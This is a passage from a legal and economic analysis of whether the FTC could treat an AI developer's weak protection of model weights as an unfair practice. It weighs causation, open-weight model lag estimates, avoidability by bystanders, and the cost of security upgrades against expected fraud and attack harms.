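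After a real theft, the FTC might have better evidence than percentages. If the developer's records showed that the state had used the known weakness, the developer could still argue that the state would have stolen the weights anyway. But it would have to persuade the court that the state had another method available and that this method would have worked.

The developer would also have to show that the second method would have worked as quickly. A state that needed another year would have obtained an older model, with less time left before other models overtook it. Detection also matters, because a company that watches its outgoing traffic may be able to interrupt the copying of a very large file. In *Wyndham*, the FTC complained not only about weak barriers but also that the company had failed to watch for the malicious software hackers had used in the previous attack.

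The defence also applies only to theft by the best-resourced states. The example involves only a foreign state, but a real developer has to guard against less capable thieves too. A known weakness may let in thieves whom a repair would have kept out, and some of them would be more inclined than a state to sell the model to criminals.

### Frauds that nobody can trace

Even if the weakness led to the theft, the FTC would still have to connect the stolen copy to actual frauds, though neither the victims nor the developer would normally know which model the criminals used.

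National statistics wouldn't help much, because no economist could reliably detect the stolen model's effect in them. The example's fraud losses come to $250 million a year. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the FTC, about a quarter more than in 2023. The stolen model would add around 2% to a total that can grow by 25% in a year for other reasons.

The FTC doesn't have to trace every fraud, though. In *Neovi*, the trial judge acknowledged that she couldn't definitively count the fraudulent checks, but McKeown accepted a broader finding that more than half the total value came from accounts the company later froze for fraud. Section 5(n) requires an injury to consumers, but it doesn't require the FTC to name them. Neovi's own database, however, showed which checks had come from its site. The FTC would need some other way to connect the stolen model with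 a group of frauds.

The best evidence would come from the criminals' equipment. If investigators seized a gang's servers, they could compare the model file with the developer's original, and even an altered copy would probably match it closely. They might then learn from the gang's messages and payment records whom it had defrauded and how much it relied on the model. Evidence from several gangs could support an estimate of the total fraud committed with the model. Without any such evidence, the developer would have a strong defence to a claim that its security had already caused fraud, and the FTC would have to argue that fraud was likely.

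### An equal model that anyone can download

The developer could also concede that criminals used the stolen copy but argue that they would soon have had an equally capable model anyway. Open-weight models keep catching up with the best closed ones, and US officials say this is partly because the makers of open-weight models use distillation. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, the stolen copy gives them no further advantage.

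Researchers measure the delay by how long ago a closed model first matched the best open model's current score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the leading open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its index of general capability, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

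In the example, criminals take $500 million over 24 months. If an equally capable open-weight model is released after four months, the criminals could have caused the losses of the remaining 20 months without the theft. If losses are spread evenly over the 24 months, only one sixth of the total, or about $83 million, is then due to the theft.

This correction probably wouldn't defeat the FTC's case by itself. Neovi argued that fraudsters already had the victims' bank details, so the victims would have had to spend time protecting their accounts anyway. McKeown answered that if a company caused or helped to cause an injury, it is "no defense" that someone else would have harmed the same consumers. She added that it was unclear whether the fraudsters could have used the details without Neovi's software. A developer would have a better argument than Neovi did, because criminals with access to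 an equal open model clearly could have managed without the stolen copy. But that argument covers only the last 20 months, and the $83 million from the first four months is still about 11 times the overcharges in *Orkin*.

This defence would therefore help the developer more when a court weighs the size of the injury. In the example, the yearly chance of the fraud losses is 3% before any theft. The expected loss is $15 million a year if all $500 million counts, and $2.5 million if only $83 million does.

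### How long the lag is

Other estimates, including a more recent one, differ from the four-month figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, gave a figure of around three months in October 2025. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

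Results for hacking differ again. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

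*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which on 3 December put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind proprietary models.

| Estimate | Capability | Lag | Fraud losses due to the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months | $63 million |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months | $83 million |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | General | About 8 months | $167 million |
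| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | $83–146 million |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | $125–146 million |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for the closer model | $64 million |

The lag could grow, and it may already be longer than public tests indicate. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open-weight models, might fall up to nine months behind because of tighter limits on chips and better defences against distillation. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public with private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the true lag were eight months rather than four, a third of the fraud losses would be due to the theft.

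The calculation also assumes that criminals get the model when the developer releases it. The lag runs from a closed model's release, but the 24 months of fraud run from the day the criminals get their copy. With a four-month lag, criminals who get the copy three months after release have it for one month before an equal open model arrives, and the theft accounts for only about $21 million. If they get it three months before release, they have it for seven months before the open model arrives, and the theft accounts for about $146 million. A court would need the dates of the release and the leak, as well as an average lag.

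The losses also might not be spread evenly over the 24 months. If criminals took a while to learn what the model can do, and monthly losses rose steadily from zero, the first four months would account for only one thirty-sixth of the total, about $14 million. If criminals instead rushed to use the model before banks adapted, those months could account for much more than a sixth.

Criminals may not even need an open model as capable as the stolen one. Much fraud requires many convincing messages, and criminals may already be able to produce those with a weaker model that costs less to run. AISI found that an attack run of equal length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. If criminals could have taken 80% as much money with the open models already available, the theft would account for only a fifth of the first four months' losses, or about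 $17 million. This is perhaps the developer's best argument on the fraud losses, and the FTC would have to answer it with evidence of how much the stolen model added to them.

### When the correction fails

The correction does not apply if no open model reaches the capability that makes the stolen one dangerous. An average lag describes past models and doesn't guarantee that the next open model will catch up. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Three months later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the latest closed models on hacking. If the gap never closed, the whole $500 million could be due to the theft.

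Criminals may also lack access to a capable model that already exists. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai had delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. Such delays lengthen the period when a stolen copy gives criminals something they can't download. A developer might also never publish its most dangerous model, either by choice or because a government forbids it.

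The correction would be circular if the theft itself produced the open model. Suppose the foreign state gives the stolen weights to a company, which trains a cheaper model on the stolen model's answers and publishes it. Criminals then no longer need the original, but the fraud they commit with the new model still results from the theft, so the developer should get no credit for that model. Distillation through the developer's ordinary service is different because it could have happened even if the weights had been perfectly secure. In a real case, it might be hard to tell which had happened. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a US science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and treats Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support. The accusation does not suggest that Moonshot had a stolen weight file.

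Applying the correction to the mass-casualty attack would require evidence about models' weapons capabilities. If the 1% chance of an attack were spread evenly over the 24 months and an equal open model appeared after four, about 0.17% would be due to the theft. But AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests, and a model can match the frontier on general tests without matching it in biology. If open models lacked the capability that made the stolen one useful to the attacker, the full 1% would still be due to the theft. To get the reduction, the developer would have to show that an equally dangerous model was about to become public, which might not reassure a court.

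## Whether the public could have avoided the harm

Even if the FTC proves that the developer's weak security caused the frauds, it must also show that the victims could not reasonably have avoided them. After a theft of weights, this condition is probably the easiest for the FTC to meet. It may be so easy to meet that the developer can use this as an argument against bringing the case at all.

### What the courts ask

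In *Orkin*, the termite case, Clark accepted the FTC's account of how people can avoid an injury. They can prevent it if they have reason to expect it and a way to stop it, or they can limit the damage afterwards if they know how. Someone who had no reason to expect the harm, or who expected it but couldn't stop it, could not reasonably have avoided it.

Clark rejected two arguments that customers could have avoided the higher fees. Orkin gave relief to customers who complained, but Clark didn't count this because Orkin did not tell the others that relief was available. Some competitors offered to take over the old contracts at the old fees. Orkin had no evidence that they would also promise to keep those fees fixed, so Clark held that switching gave customers no real choice.

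In *Neovi*, the company argued that victims of its fraudulent checks could have gone to their banks. Judge McKeown asked whether the victims had "a free and informed choice" and rejected the argument. She relied on the trial judge's reasoning that some victims probably never noticed the withdrawals, and that those who did went without their money until the bank restored it. A later refund therefore doesn't make the original injury avoidable.

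The word "reasonably" also limits how much effort people have to make to avoid harm. In a footnote to its 1980 statement, the FTC conceded that people can in some sense avoid any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test every product or by suing, but said these steps may be too expensive to be practical.

### What a bystander could do

A bystander cannot influence the developer's security or know that it is weak. A grandmother who hears her grandson's cloned voice can only protect herself once the criminal calls. She could hang up and ring her grandson on his usual number, or ask for a password the family had agreed on. A bakery could phone its flour supplier before paying an invoice with new bank details.

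The developer would say that these precautions are easy and well known, so a careful person would not have lost the money. That argument is somewhat persuasive for crude scams, but many people already take such precautions, and criminals adapt their stories to get around them. The FTC could also concede that careless victims could have avoided their losses. If one victim in five had ignored a clear warning from a bank, the other 4 million would still have lost $400 million.

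The risk to each person from this particular theft is also too small to justify much extra effort. If criminals get the model, they take $500 million from a country of about 340 million people, or $1.47 per person on average. The chance of the theft is 3% for each year the weakness stays open, so the average expected loss is about 4 cents a year. It would be unreasonable to expect people to spend even a few minutes a year preventing it. They have better reasons to guard against fraud in general, but someone who takes ordinary care and still loses $100 has done enough.

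Victims could do little afterwards. Federal law generally requires banks to refund electronic payments that a consumer did not authorise, but usually not payments that a fraudster tricked the consumer into sending. Those rules don't cover business accounts, so the bakery might have even less protection.

People could do almost nothing to avoid harm from the mass-casualty attack, because they would not know where or when it was coming. It would be unreasonable to expect them to leave a city or wear a mask every day because of a one in 110 million yearly chance of death. Treatment might save some of those exposed, but the 10,000 people counted in the example are those who die.

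No individual can prevent the strategic loss. Voting for politicians who take AI security seriously is not a way for "consumers themselves" to avoid an injury, and one vote would not stop a theft. The public's inability to avoid the loss doesn't help the FTC much, because the strategic loss isn't a consumer injury.

### Why switching developers doesn't help

The developer's customers can move to a rival with better security, but they would be just as exposed to the stolen model as before, because criminals can target them whichever AI service they use. This differs from an ordinary data breach, where a traveller who avoids a careless hotel keeps her card number out of its computers. Switching AI developers would help only if enough customers left to make the careless developer fix the weakness.

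Paying more for the safer product would therefore be close to charity, because nearly all of any benefit would go to strangers. If the rival charges an extra $1 a month, the customer pays $12 more a year, while her own expected fraud loss is about 4 cents and switching barely changes it.

Most customers couldn't compare developers' security. A developer is unlikely to advertise a known weakness, and a detailed description of it would help thieves. The FTC addressed a similar lack of information in 1979, when it required sellers of home insulation to disclose its R-value, a measure of how well it resists heat flow, because, as Beales recounts, buyers could not make rational decisions without it.

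A security rating for AI developers could also inform customers, but it would give them little reason to act. Insulation's R-value helps a homeowner predict her own heating bill, whereas a rating for weight security would mostly describe risks to other people. Businesses that keep confidential files on a developer's servers have more reason to ask about security, but the controls that protect their files may not protect the weights.

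### The pollution objection

These bystanders are in much the same position as people who live downstream of a leaking chemical plant, who can't protect themselves by refusing to buy its products. Economists call harm that a transaction does to people outside it an external cost. Weak security at an AI developer creates an external cost too, because the developer saves money and its customers may pay less, while strangers bear much of the risk.

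The developer could argue that the FTC's unfairness power was never meant for external costs. In 1980 the FTC wrote that it relies on buyers' choices to govern the market and usually intervenes when a seller creates or exploits "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". Its examples included withholding information about a product's performance and selling fake cures to seriously ill cancer patients. It added that it would need convincing evidence that a practice was "distorting the operation of the market" if it had no established public policy to rely on. Clark also traced the avoidability condition to the FTC's reliance on free and informed choice.

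On this reading, the FTC asks whether people could have avoided an injury to find out whether a seller interfered with their choices. A bystander had no choice for the seller to interfere with. If an unavoidable injury were enough, the FTC would automatically meet the condition for bystanders, and a company would have a better defence against its own customers than against strangers. Pertschuk would also have been right to suggest in 1977 that the FTC could pursue polluters.

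The FTC's best reply is that Section 5(n) doesn't mention obstructed choices, so an injury that nobody could avoid is "not reasonably avoidable", whatever the reason. Congress wrote about obstruction in 2010, when it let a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), act against "abusive" practices. These include materially interfering with a consumer's ability to understand the terms of a financial product. A law from 2010 is only modest evidence of what Congress meant by Section 5(n) in 1994, but it shows that a requirement of obstruction is easy to write.

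The 1980 statement is also weaker support for the objection than it first appears. The FTC wrote only that "most" of its unfairness matters involved obstacles to choice, and the child in its razor-blade example was not deciding whether to buy anything. The law professor Luke Herrine points out in *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025) that the statement isn't binding and that courts have not used its language about choice to limit the FTC's power. The only judicial attempt he knows of to impose something like the narrow reading was a 1985 dissent.

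It is reasonable for a company to have a weaker defence when the people harmed are strangers rather than customers. Strangers never agreed to bear the risk and get nothing in return, whereas a customer who accepts it may get a lower price.

The FTC could also cite *Accusearch* and *Neovi*, where courts upheld claims for people outside the transaction, but these rulings only partly answer the objection. The phone subscribers had tried to keep their records private, and the account holders had not agreed to pay anyone, so each company helped to override a decision that belonged to the victim. The fraud losses are similar in one respect, because the criminal interferes with the grandmother's decision by deceiving her into sending money. But the developer's failure only makes that deception easier. The mass-casualty attack may not have interfered with any decision by its victims, so the objection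 is considerably stronger against counting the deaths.

The FTC might finally reply that its power is still limited because it must prove that the conduct caused substantial injury and that the harm outweighs the benefits. Those conditions would stop it from suing a useful factory whose smoke did slight harm, but not one that saved $1 million a year by dumping waste that caused its neighbours $50 million in illness. Some people would welcome a case against the second factory, but the FTC might still sue a company that had followed the environmental regulator's rules. The FTC may choose not to bring such cases, as it did with aerosol propellants, but its commissioners could later decide otherwise.

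A judge who shared this concern could use the major-questions doctrine, under which an agency needs especially clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political significance. In 2023 a federal trial court in Texas applied it to the CFPB, whose unfairness test has nearly the same wording as the FTC's. The court held that Congress had not clearly allowed the CFPB to treat discrimination by financial companies as an unfair practice. Herrine thinks the court misunderstood a power that Congress deliberately left open-ended. A developer would certainly cite the ruling, because the security of frontier AI is an important question.

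### Choice or domination

The pollution objection reflects a disagreement about what the unfairness test is for. Beales sees the FTC's role as correcting market failures that stop people from making informed choices, and then respecting the choices they make. He gives the examples of fast food and fast cars, which some might argue do more harm than good. People who understand the risks can avoid them, so he thinks any ban should come from Congress rather than the FTC.

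Taken literally, this account gives bystanders very little protection, because they have no informed choice for the FTC to restore. Telling every American how weak the developer's security was would not make them any safer from the stolen model. But economists also count external costs as market failures, and Beales himself doesn't confine unfairness to buyers.

Beales defends the FTC's complaint against Brian Westby, who advertised an adult website with junk email and put other people's addresses in the "from" line. The owners of those addresses received thousands of bounced messages and hundreds of angry replies. Beales calls them "innocent bystanders". A deception claim could not help them because they had not relied on anything Westby told them, but Beales writes that unfairness "easily reaches the problem". He adds that they could not have foreseen the harm or protected themselves, since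 anyone with an email account was vulnerable.

*Westby* is weak legal authority because Beales describes the FTC's allegations, not a ruling. Westby also used the victims' addresses himself, with no thief in between. Still, anyone who accepts the FTC's claim against Westby can't reject the fraud losses merely because the victims were strangers to the developer. Beales would have a stronger reason to resist a case based on the mass-casualty attack or the strategic loss, because he thinks the FTC should not make "essentially political choices" about which public policies to pursue.

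Herrine rejects the idea that well-informed shoppers can restrain sellers. The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of FTC Unfairness Authority Conference Call with Luke Herrine* records his view that the FTC adopted this economic approach to limit its unfairness power after the backlash in Congress, and he names Beales as someone who thinks this way. He thinks the FTC should instead stop sellers from dominating consumers, by which he means damaging people's interests by controlling the conditions in which they make decisions.

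He also treats avoidability as a matter of degree, so regulators have to decide how much effort they can fairly expect of people. He argues that if the staff of one shop shout homophobic abuse, gay customers should not have to shop elsewhere, even if every other shop nearby is polite. He would give priority to the people most vulnerable to manipulation. A developer would therefore find it harder to blame an 80-year-old for believing a cloned voice, even if the voice would not have fooled a bank's fraud investigator.

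Herrine's account doesn't fit bystanders neatly either, because it concerns sellers' power over their customers. The FTC could try to extend it to bystanders, who are arguably more in a developer's power than any customer because they can't bargain with the developer, take their business elsewhere or find out what it is doing. But the same is true of people who live beside a factory, so this extension would also let the FTC pursue polluters.

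Herrine writes that when a new issue goes beyond settled policy, an agency would often do well to wait for guidance from Congress, though that guidance need not be a statute. He would probably give less weight than Beales to the fact that bystanders had no purchase decision to make, but he might still want some sign from Congress before the FTC began regulating how AI companies guard their weights.

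## Weighing the harm against the benefits of weaker security

Under the remaining condition, a practice that causes substantial, unavoidable injury is still not unfair if its benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the harm. The FTC wrote in 1980 that most business practices have mixed effects and it would not call one unfair "unless it is injurious in its net effects".

The harm should be weighed only against the benefits that repairing the weakness would take away. The FTC would be challenging the developer's decision to leave a known weakness open, and customers would still have the model after a repair. The model's other benefits, from debugging software to explaining a blood test, therefore don't belong in the comparison, though a developer would like to count them. In *Harvester*, the commissioners likewise compared the burns with the cost of a warning, not with the value of tractors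 to farmers.

A repair mainly takes money and time. The developer's own savings from skipping it may not count as a benefit, because money kept as profit helps neither consumers nor competition. In *Wyndham*, Judge Ambro referred to the costs that stronger security would impose on consumers. The 1980 statement is broader, covering costs to the parties in the case and burdens on society, including paperwork and "reduced incentives to innovation and capital formation". A judge would probably count the whole cost of a repair, since a company with a large new bill tends to raise prices or cut research. The calculations below also count the whole cost, which favours the developer.

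The FTC has also counted the wider benefits a remedy might have. In 1975 it made lenders responsible for some misconduct by the sellers whose customers they financed. It expected costs across the economy to fall because lenders would stop dealing with the worst sellers. Better protection for weights could also have wider benefits, for instance if some of the same controls protected customers' files.

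### Faster progress against a rival state

The developer might also argue that strict security slows research, and that slower American research helps China. On this view, the country gains more from faster research than it loses from slightly weaker security.

The statute leaves little room to count a national lead over China as a benefit of weaker security. "Competition" in the FTC Act ordinarily means rivalry between businesses in a market. A lead over a foreign government is also not a benefit to consumers, for the same reason that losing the lead is not an injury to them. A court that credited the developer with strengthening the country but ignored the strategic loss from theft would be counting national security only when it helped the defendant. The FTC would be just as inconsistent if it relied on that loss and then objected to any mention of the race with China.

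The developer could answer that the test counts a broader range of benefits than injuries, since injury must fall on consumers while benefits may go to consumers "or to competition". Under that wording, evidence that faster research keeps more companies in the market might count. Evidence that American companies are ahead of Chinese ones would not obviously count, because a benefit to particular competitors is different from a benefit to competition.

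If tighter security delays a model by a month, customers wait a month longer for a better product. That delay still counts as a loss to consumers, regardless of what is happening in China.

If a court did weigh national security, it would have to count the harms as well as the benefits, so raising the subject might hurt the developer's case. A laboratory that moves fast and loses its weights also speeds up the rival. The net effect depends on how much time the laboratory saved and how much the copy is worth to the state that took it, which a judge in a consumer-protection case is badly placed to work out.

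### What stronger protection involves

Some weaknesses cost almost nothing to fix. Wyndham's hotel could have changed the password "micros" in a minute. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service is much harder. Most discussion of how to do it uses five security levels that RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defined after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

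| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
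| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND wrote that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next, and that SL4 sacrifices much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some wanting no more than a few dozen and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Each side in a lawsuit could therefore find a respectable expert to support it.

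RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what it would require. The standard is meant to withstand an attacker equivalent to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Under the draft, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and large transfers between buildings travel on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. The only workaround in the draft, described there as speculative, is to carry updates between sites once a day.

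The draft's target is to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, because secure buildings and suitable chips take years to plan and build. An FTC complaint that faulted a developer for not having SL5 in 2026 would therefore fail. The agency would need to identify a weakness the developer could have fixed at the time.

### What developers have done so far

A year earlier, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft, roughly estimated in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few had perhaps started on SL4 and that some were well behind. This was her own impression, not an audit. She also warned that government-style secrecy, in which each employee knows only a fragment of the work, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

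The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise found large differences between developers. Some had committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records that in May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a foreign state, from the scope of the security standard for its more dangerous models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* later reported that implementing the standard as a whole had proved feasible. A competitor could therefore hardly claim that no company can meet such a standard and stay in business.

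Anthropic went further in April 2026 with a company-wide effort described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers stopped training models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The company gave fewer accounts standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By early summer, most teams had met their targets and could return to their earlier work.

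Anthropic didn't publish a cost. If each of the 150 engineers cost the company $500,000 a year and the work took three months, their time came to about $19 million. That estimate leaves out the researchers and the delayed features, which may have cost more, but it includes work on reliability and privacy that did little to protect the weights. So an upgrade could realistically cost tens of millions of dollars.

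Delays to research are harder to put a dollar value on. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training one new model so it could better protect its weights, according to NDTV's report on the company's stock-market filing. OpenAI stopped some work on its Astra model in August 2026 because it did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has also estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, but a developer could not fairly count that computing power as a burden of protecting weights, because the monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving models.

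The most expensive measures may not be practical yet. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that early discussions left the company sceptical that isolated networks are feasible within one or two years. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for public investment in protections that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". Some of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but their point is plausible, since most of the benefit of guarding weights goes to people who have no dealings with the developer. The lack of a commercial justification doesn't help the developer much in this comparison, though, because the FTC counts injury to consumers even when the company causing it would gain nothing by preventing it.

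### Putting numbers on the example

Weighing the harm against the benefits in the hypothetical theft requires a dollar value for preventing a death. US agencies use such a value to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and they base it on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The example uses $13 million, close to the Department of Transportation's figure in recent years.

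The expected fraud loss is $15 million a year (3% of $500 million). The 10,000 deaths in the attack, valued at $13 million each, would be a loss of $130 billion. With a 0.03% chance of the attack each year, the expected loss from those deaths is $39 million a year. The two expected losses total $54 million a year.

Suppose an upgrade would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. Both harms depend on the theft, so the upgrade would remove 60% of each, or $32.4 million in total. If the upgrade costs $25 million a year, leaving the weakness open does more harm than good, and the FTC meets this condition. If it costs $100 million a year, the savings from skipping it outweigh the harm, and the FTC's claim fails.

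Raising the dollar value placed on a life by $1 million adds only $3 million to the expected yearly loss. The court's choice of which harms to count matters much more, as does whether it reduces them because criminals could soon download an equally capable open model. With a four-month lag, only one sixth of the harm is due to the theft.

| Harms the court counts | Expected yearly loss | Loss the upgrade avoids | Is avoided loss above $25 million? | Is it above $100 million? |
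|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fraud losses and deaths | $54 million | $32.4 million | Yes | No |
| One sixth of fraud losses, all deaths | $41.5 million | $24.9 million | No, by $0.1 million | No |
| One sixth of both | $9 million | $5.4 million | No | No |
| All fraud losses, no deaths | $15 million | $9 million | No | No |
| One sixth of fraud losses, no deaths | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | No | No |

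The deaths make up 72% of the $54 million, and they are the harm a court is most likely to reject as too improbable. Without them, even the full fraud losses would justify spending only $9 million a year on this upgrade.

The estimate of deaths also depends on a guess that a leak to criminals brings a 1% chance of an attack. If the chance is below about 0.7%, the $25 million upgrade isn't worthwhile, even counting all the fraud losses. No expert could reliably tell 0.7% from 1% for an event that has never happened. The FTC doesn't have to prove its figures to that precision, but a judge who saw that such a small change reverses the result might well conclude that the agency had not shown net harm.

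The upgrade might also work less well than the example assumes. RAND warned that a thief has several independent routes to the weights, so heavy spending on blocking one doesn't make up for a gap in another. A state that can't get in its usual way may bribe an employee instead. If the upgrade cut the chance of theft only to 8%, it would avoid $10.8 million of harm, and the $25 million version would cost more than the harm it avoided, even with every death counted.

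Some adjustments favour the FTC. The example treats the cost as yearly, but part of a real upgrade is a one-off expense. An upgrade that cost $100 million once and lasted four years would average $25 million a year, ignoring interest, and would pass if the court counted all the fraud losses and deaths. The developer also loses less business to theft. If a theft would cost it $200 million in lost business, cutting the yearly chance of theft by six percentage points saves it an average of $12 million a year, so the net cost of a $25 million-a-year upgrade is $13 million a year.

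The FTC would do best to base its case on a cheap repair rather than the expensive programme. Suppose an old account can still access the weights, and that closing it and checking for others costs $1 million and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 9%. That avoids $5.4 million of expected harm, or $1.5 million if the court counts only fraud. Both figures exceed the cost of the repair, but the second would not if the court also reduced the fraud losses to one sixth. The FTC would have to persuade the court to consider this repair separately. The developer would reply that security teams always have a long list of such repairs and can't do them all at once, which is true, but less persuasive if it had known about this one for a year.

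### Leaving out the strategic loss

None of these totals includes the strategic loss from a rival state possessing a frontier model, which has a 10% chance of occurring each year but no dollar estimate. Leaving this loss out of the legal comparison has the same effect as valuing it at zero, though hardly anyone in Washington thinks it would be harmless.

With all the fraud losses and deaths counted, the benefits of the $100 million upgrade fall $67.6 million short of its cost. Since the upgrade cuts the chance of theft by six percentage points, it would be worth buying if the theft also caused a strategic loss that the country would pay about $1.1 billion to prevent. If the fraud losses and deaths are only one sixth as large, the $25 million upgrade needs a strategic loss of about $330 million to be worth buying.

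Neither sum seems extravagant next to the $1 billion that Thiergart and Tzfati's draft assumes an attacker might spend. But that budget reflects what the weights are worth to the thief, which may differ from what Americans would lose. Their loss is also smaller if an equally capable open model would reach the rival in four months anyway. Still, if that loss is not counted, the FTC could easily be unable to show that an upgrade was worth the money, even when it is good for the country.

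The omission can sometimes favour the FTC, because slowing American research would also do strategic harm. If the upgrade delayed research and the country valued the lost time more than the reduced risk of theft, counting both would weaken the FTC's case.

### If the developer could have published the weights anyway

A developer may lawfully publish its weights for anyone to download, and many people would welcome it. The developer could therefore argue that failing to secure them can't be unfair. Publication makes the model available to every state and every criminal, whereas theft gives it to one state and perhaps some criminals.

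US officials have described benefits of publishing model weights. In a July 2024 blog post, the FTC's technology staff wrote that open-weight models could encourage innovation and competition, widen choice and reduce costs, and that models running on people's own devices could improve privacy. Section 5(n) requires the FTC to count benefits like these. The staff also warned that cheaper access would help people who want to use AI for "spam, scams, and other harmful uses". Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, praised the post at a public FTC meeting. Also in July 2024, NTIA (2024), an agency of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government embrace open models while monitoring the risks of powerful ones.

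The Trump administration has continued federal support for open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release them. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that a more recent White House framework leaves open-weight models out of federal security review. A trade report is weak evidence of what the framework requires, however.

The plan also affects how the FTC is likely to weigh lost innovation. It directed the agency to review earlier investigations for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation" (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency relied on an earlier dissent by Ferguson, now its chairman, who objected to treating a tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

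A developer would quote that line. But the FTC also found that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that its users would break the law with the tool. A developer that knows of a security flaw, and whose own safety reports describe what criminals could do with the model, is in a worse position than Rytr. The FTC could also order it to fix the flaw without restricting what the model does for paying customers.

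The 1980 statement gives the argument from publication some legal support. In it, the FTC wrote that if a public policy affirmatively allows a practice, the agency should reconsider whether the practice does net harm. But the policies on open models support publishing weights, not leaving unpublished weights where a foreign state can take them. Publication lets a start-up build on the model, a hospital run it privately and a university look for its flaws. None of them can lawfully use a stolen copy. Theft gives the capability to the thief and his buyers, and exposes the public to most of the danger of publication with almost none of its benefits.

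Secrecy may also make theft worse than publication. Banks and software companies can test a published model and prepare for what criminals will do with it, but they may not know that a stolen copy exists. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that stolen weights might come without any of the mitigations that can accompany a deliberate release, and that whoever holds them has no reputation or business to protect.

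The developer's argument also assumes that publishing the model would itself be fair. No general federal law forbids publication, but the unfairness test can reach conduct that no other law forbids, as the Tenth Circuit held in *Accusearch*. The FTC objected to how Philip Morris gave away razor blades, for example, although giving them away was lawful. If a company published a model that gave criminals a dangerous new ability, the FTC could apply the same test to that decision and count the benefits of openness in the company's favour.

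For the most dangerous models, the benefits of publication might not outweigh the harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them against a wide range of well-defended targets, with little human direction. The company said that such a model needs stronger safeguards even during development. A company that takes this view of its own model would struggle to argue in court that it could just as well have published the weights.

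Withholding a model doesn't by itself show that the model is dangerous, however. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open release, points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A developer may therefore withhold a model that would do more good if released. It may also publish one that does more harm than good, because strangers bear the harm from misuse. The FTC would need evidence of why the developer withheld the model, such as safety tests or internal memos.

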